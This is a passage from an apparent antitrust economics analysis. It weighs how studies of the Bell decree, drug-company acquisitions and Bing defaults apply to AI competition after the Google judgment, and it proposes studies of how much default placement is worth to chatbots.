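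The 17% from the 1956 decree is also not a forecast for data sharing. Bell's patents were already public, so the decree only had to remove the fee and Bell's right to refuse a licence. The patents described methods that stayed useful for years, and almost anyone could get a licence. Google's query data, by contrast, is secret, goes out of date, and will be shared only with qualified competitors.

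Free access to Bell's technology helped companies whose customers Bell didn't control, and that pattern may carry over to AI. Google has less control over chatbots' users than over search engines' users, because chatbots depend less on defaults. If the pattern holds, AI companies could gain more from Google's index and search results than new search engines would. The estimate from Bing's logs suggests that they would gain less from the click data.

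The drug study would be the hardest to repeat for AI products. A drug project has a name, a stated purpose and a series of trials, so researchers can tell when it ends. An AI feature may be renamed, merged into another product or dropped without any record. When a platform hires a start-up's staff, the product may close because the platform wanted the staff. In the drug study, only 22% of the inventors at acquired companies went on to work for the buyer, which helped the researchers rule out that explanation. Character.AI's co-founder returned to Google as part of the companies' deal, so the same test would be of little use there. Patents are a poor substitute for project records because AI companies can publish their methods or keep them secret instead of patenting them. Patents and products also followed different trends after the *Microsoft* settlement.

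None of these studies measures AI launches against a platform's market power, but the Google judgment makes such a study possible. Google can now pay for placement for only one year at a time, and its partners' contracts presumably don't all end in the same month. A researcher with the contract dates could check whether phone makers whose contracts are up for renewal are more likely to add a rival assistant than other phone makers are at the same time. Researchers could also repeat the Bing experiment with assistants fairly cheaply, by paying Android users to replace Gemini for two weeks and counting how many go back. Both studies would help show how much being the default is worth to a chatbot, a question on which the foreclosure argument has so far relied on evidence from search. Neither would show what Google might have released in 2021.
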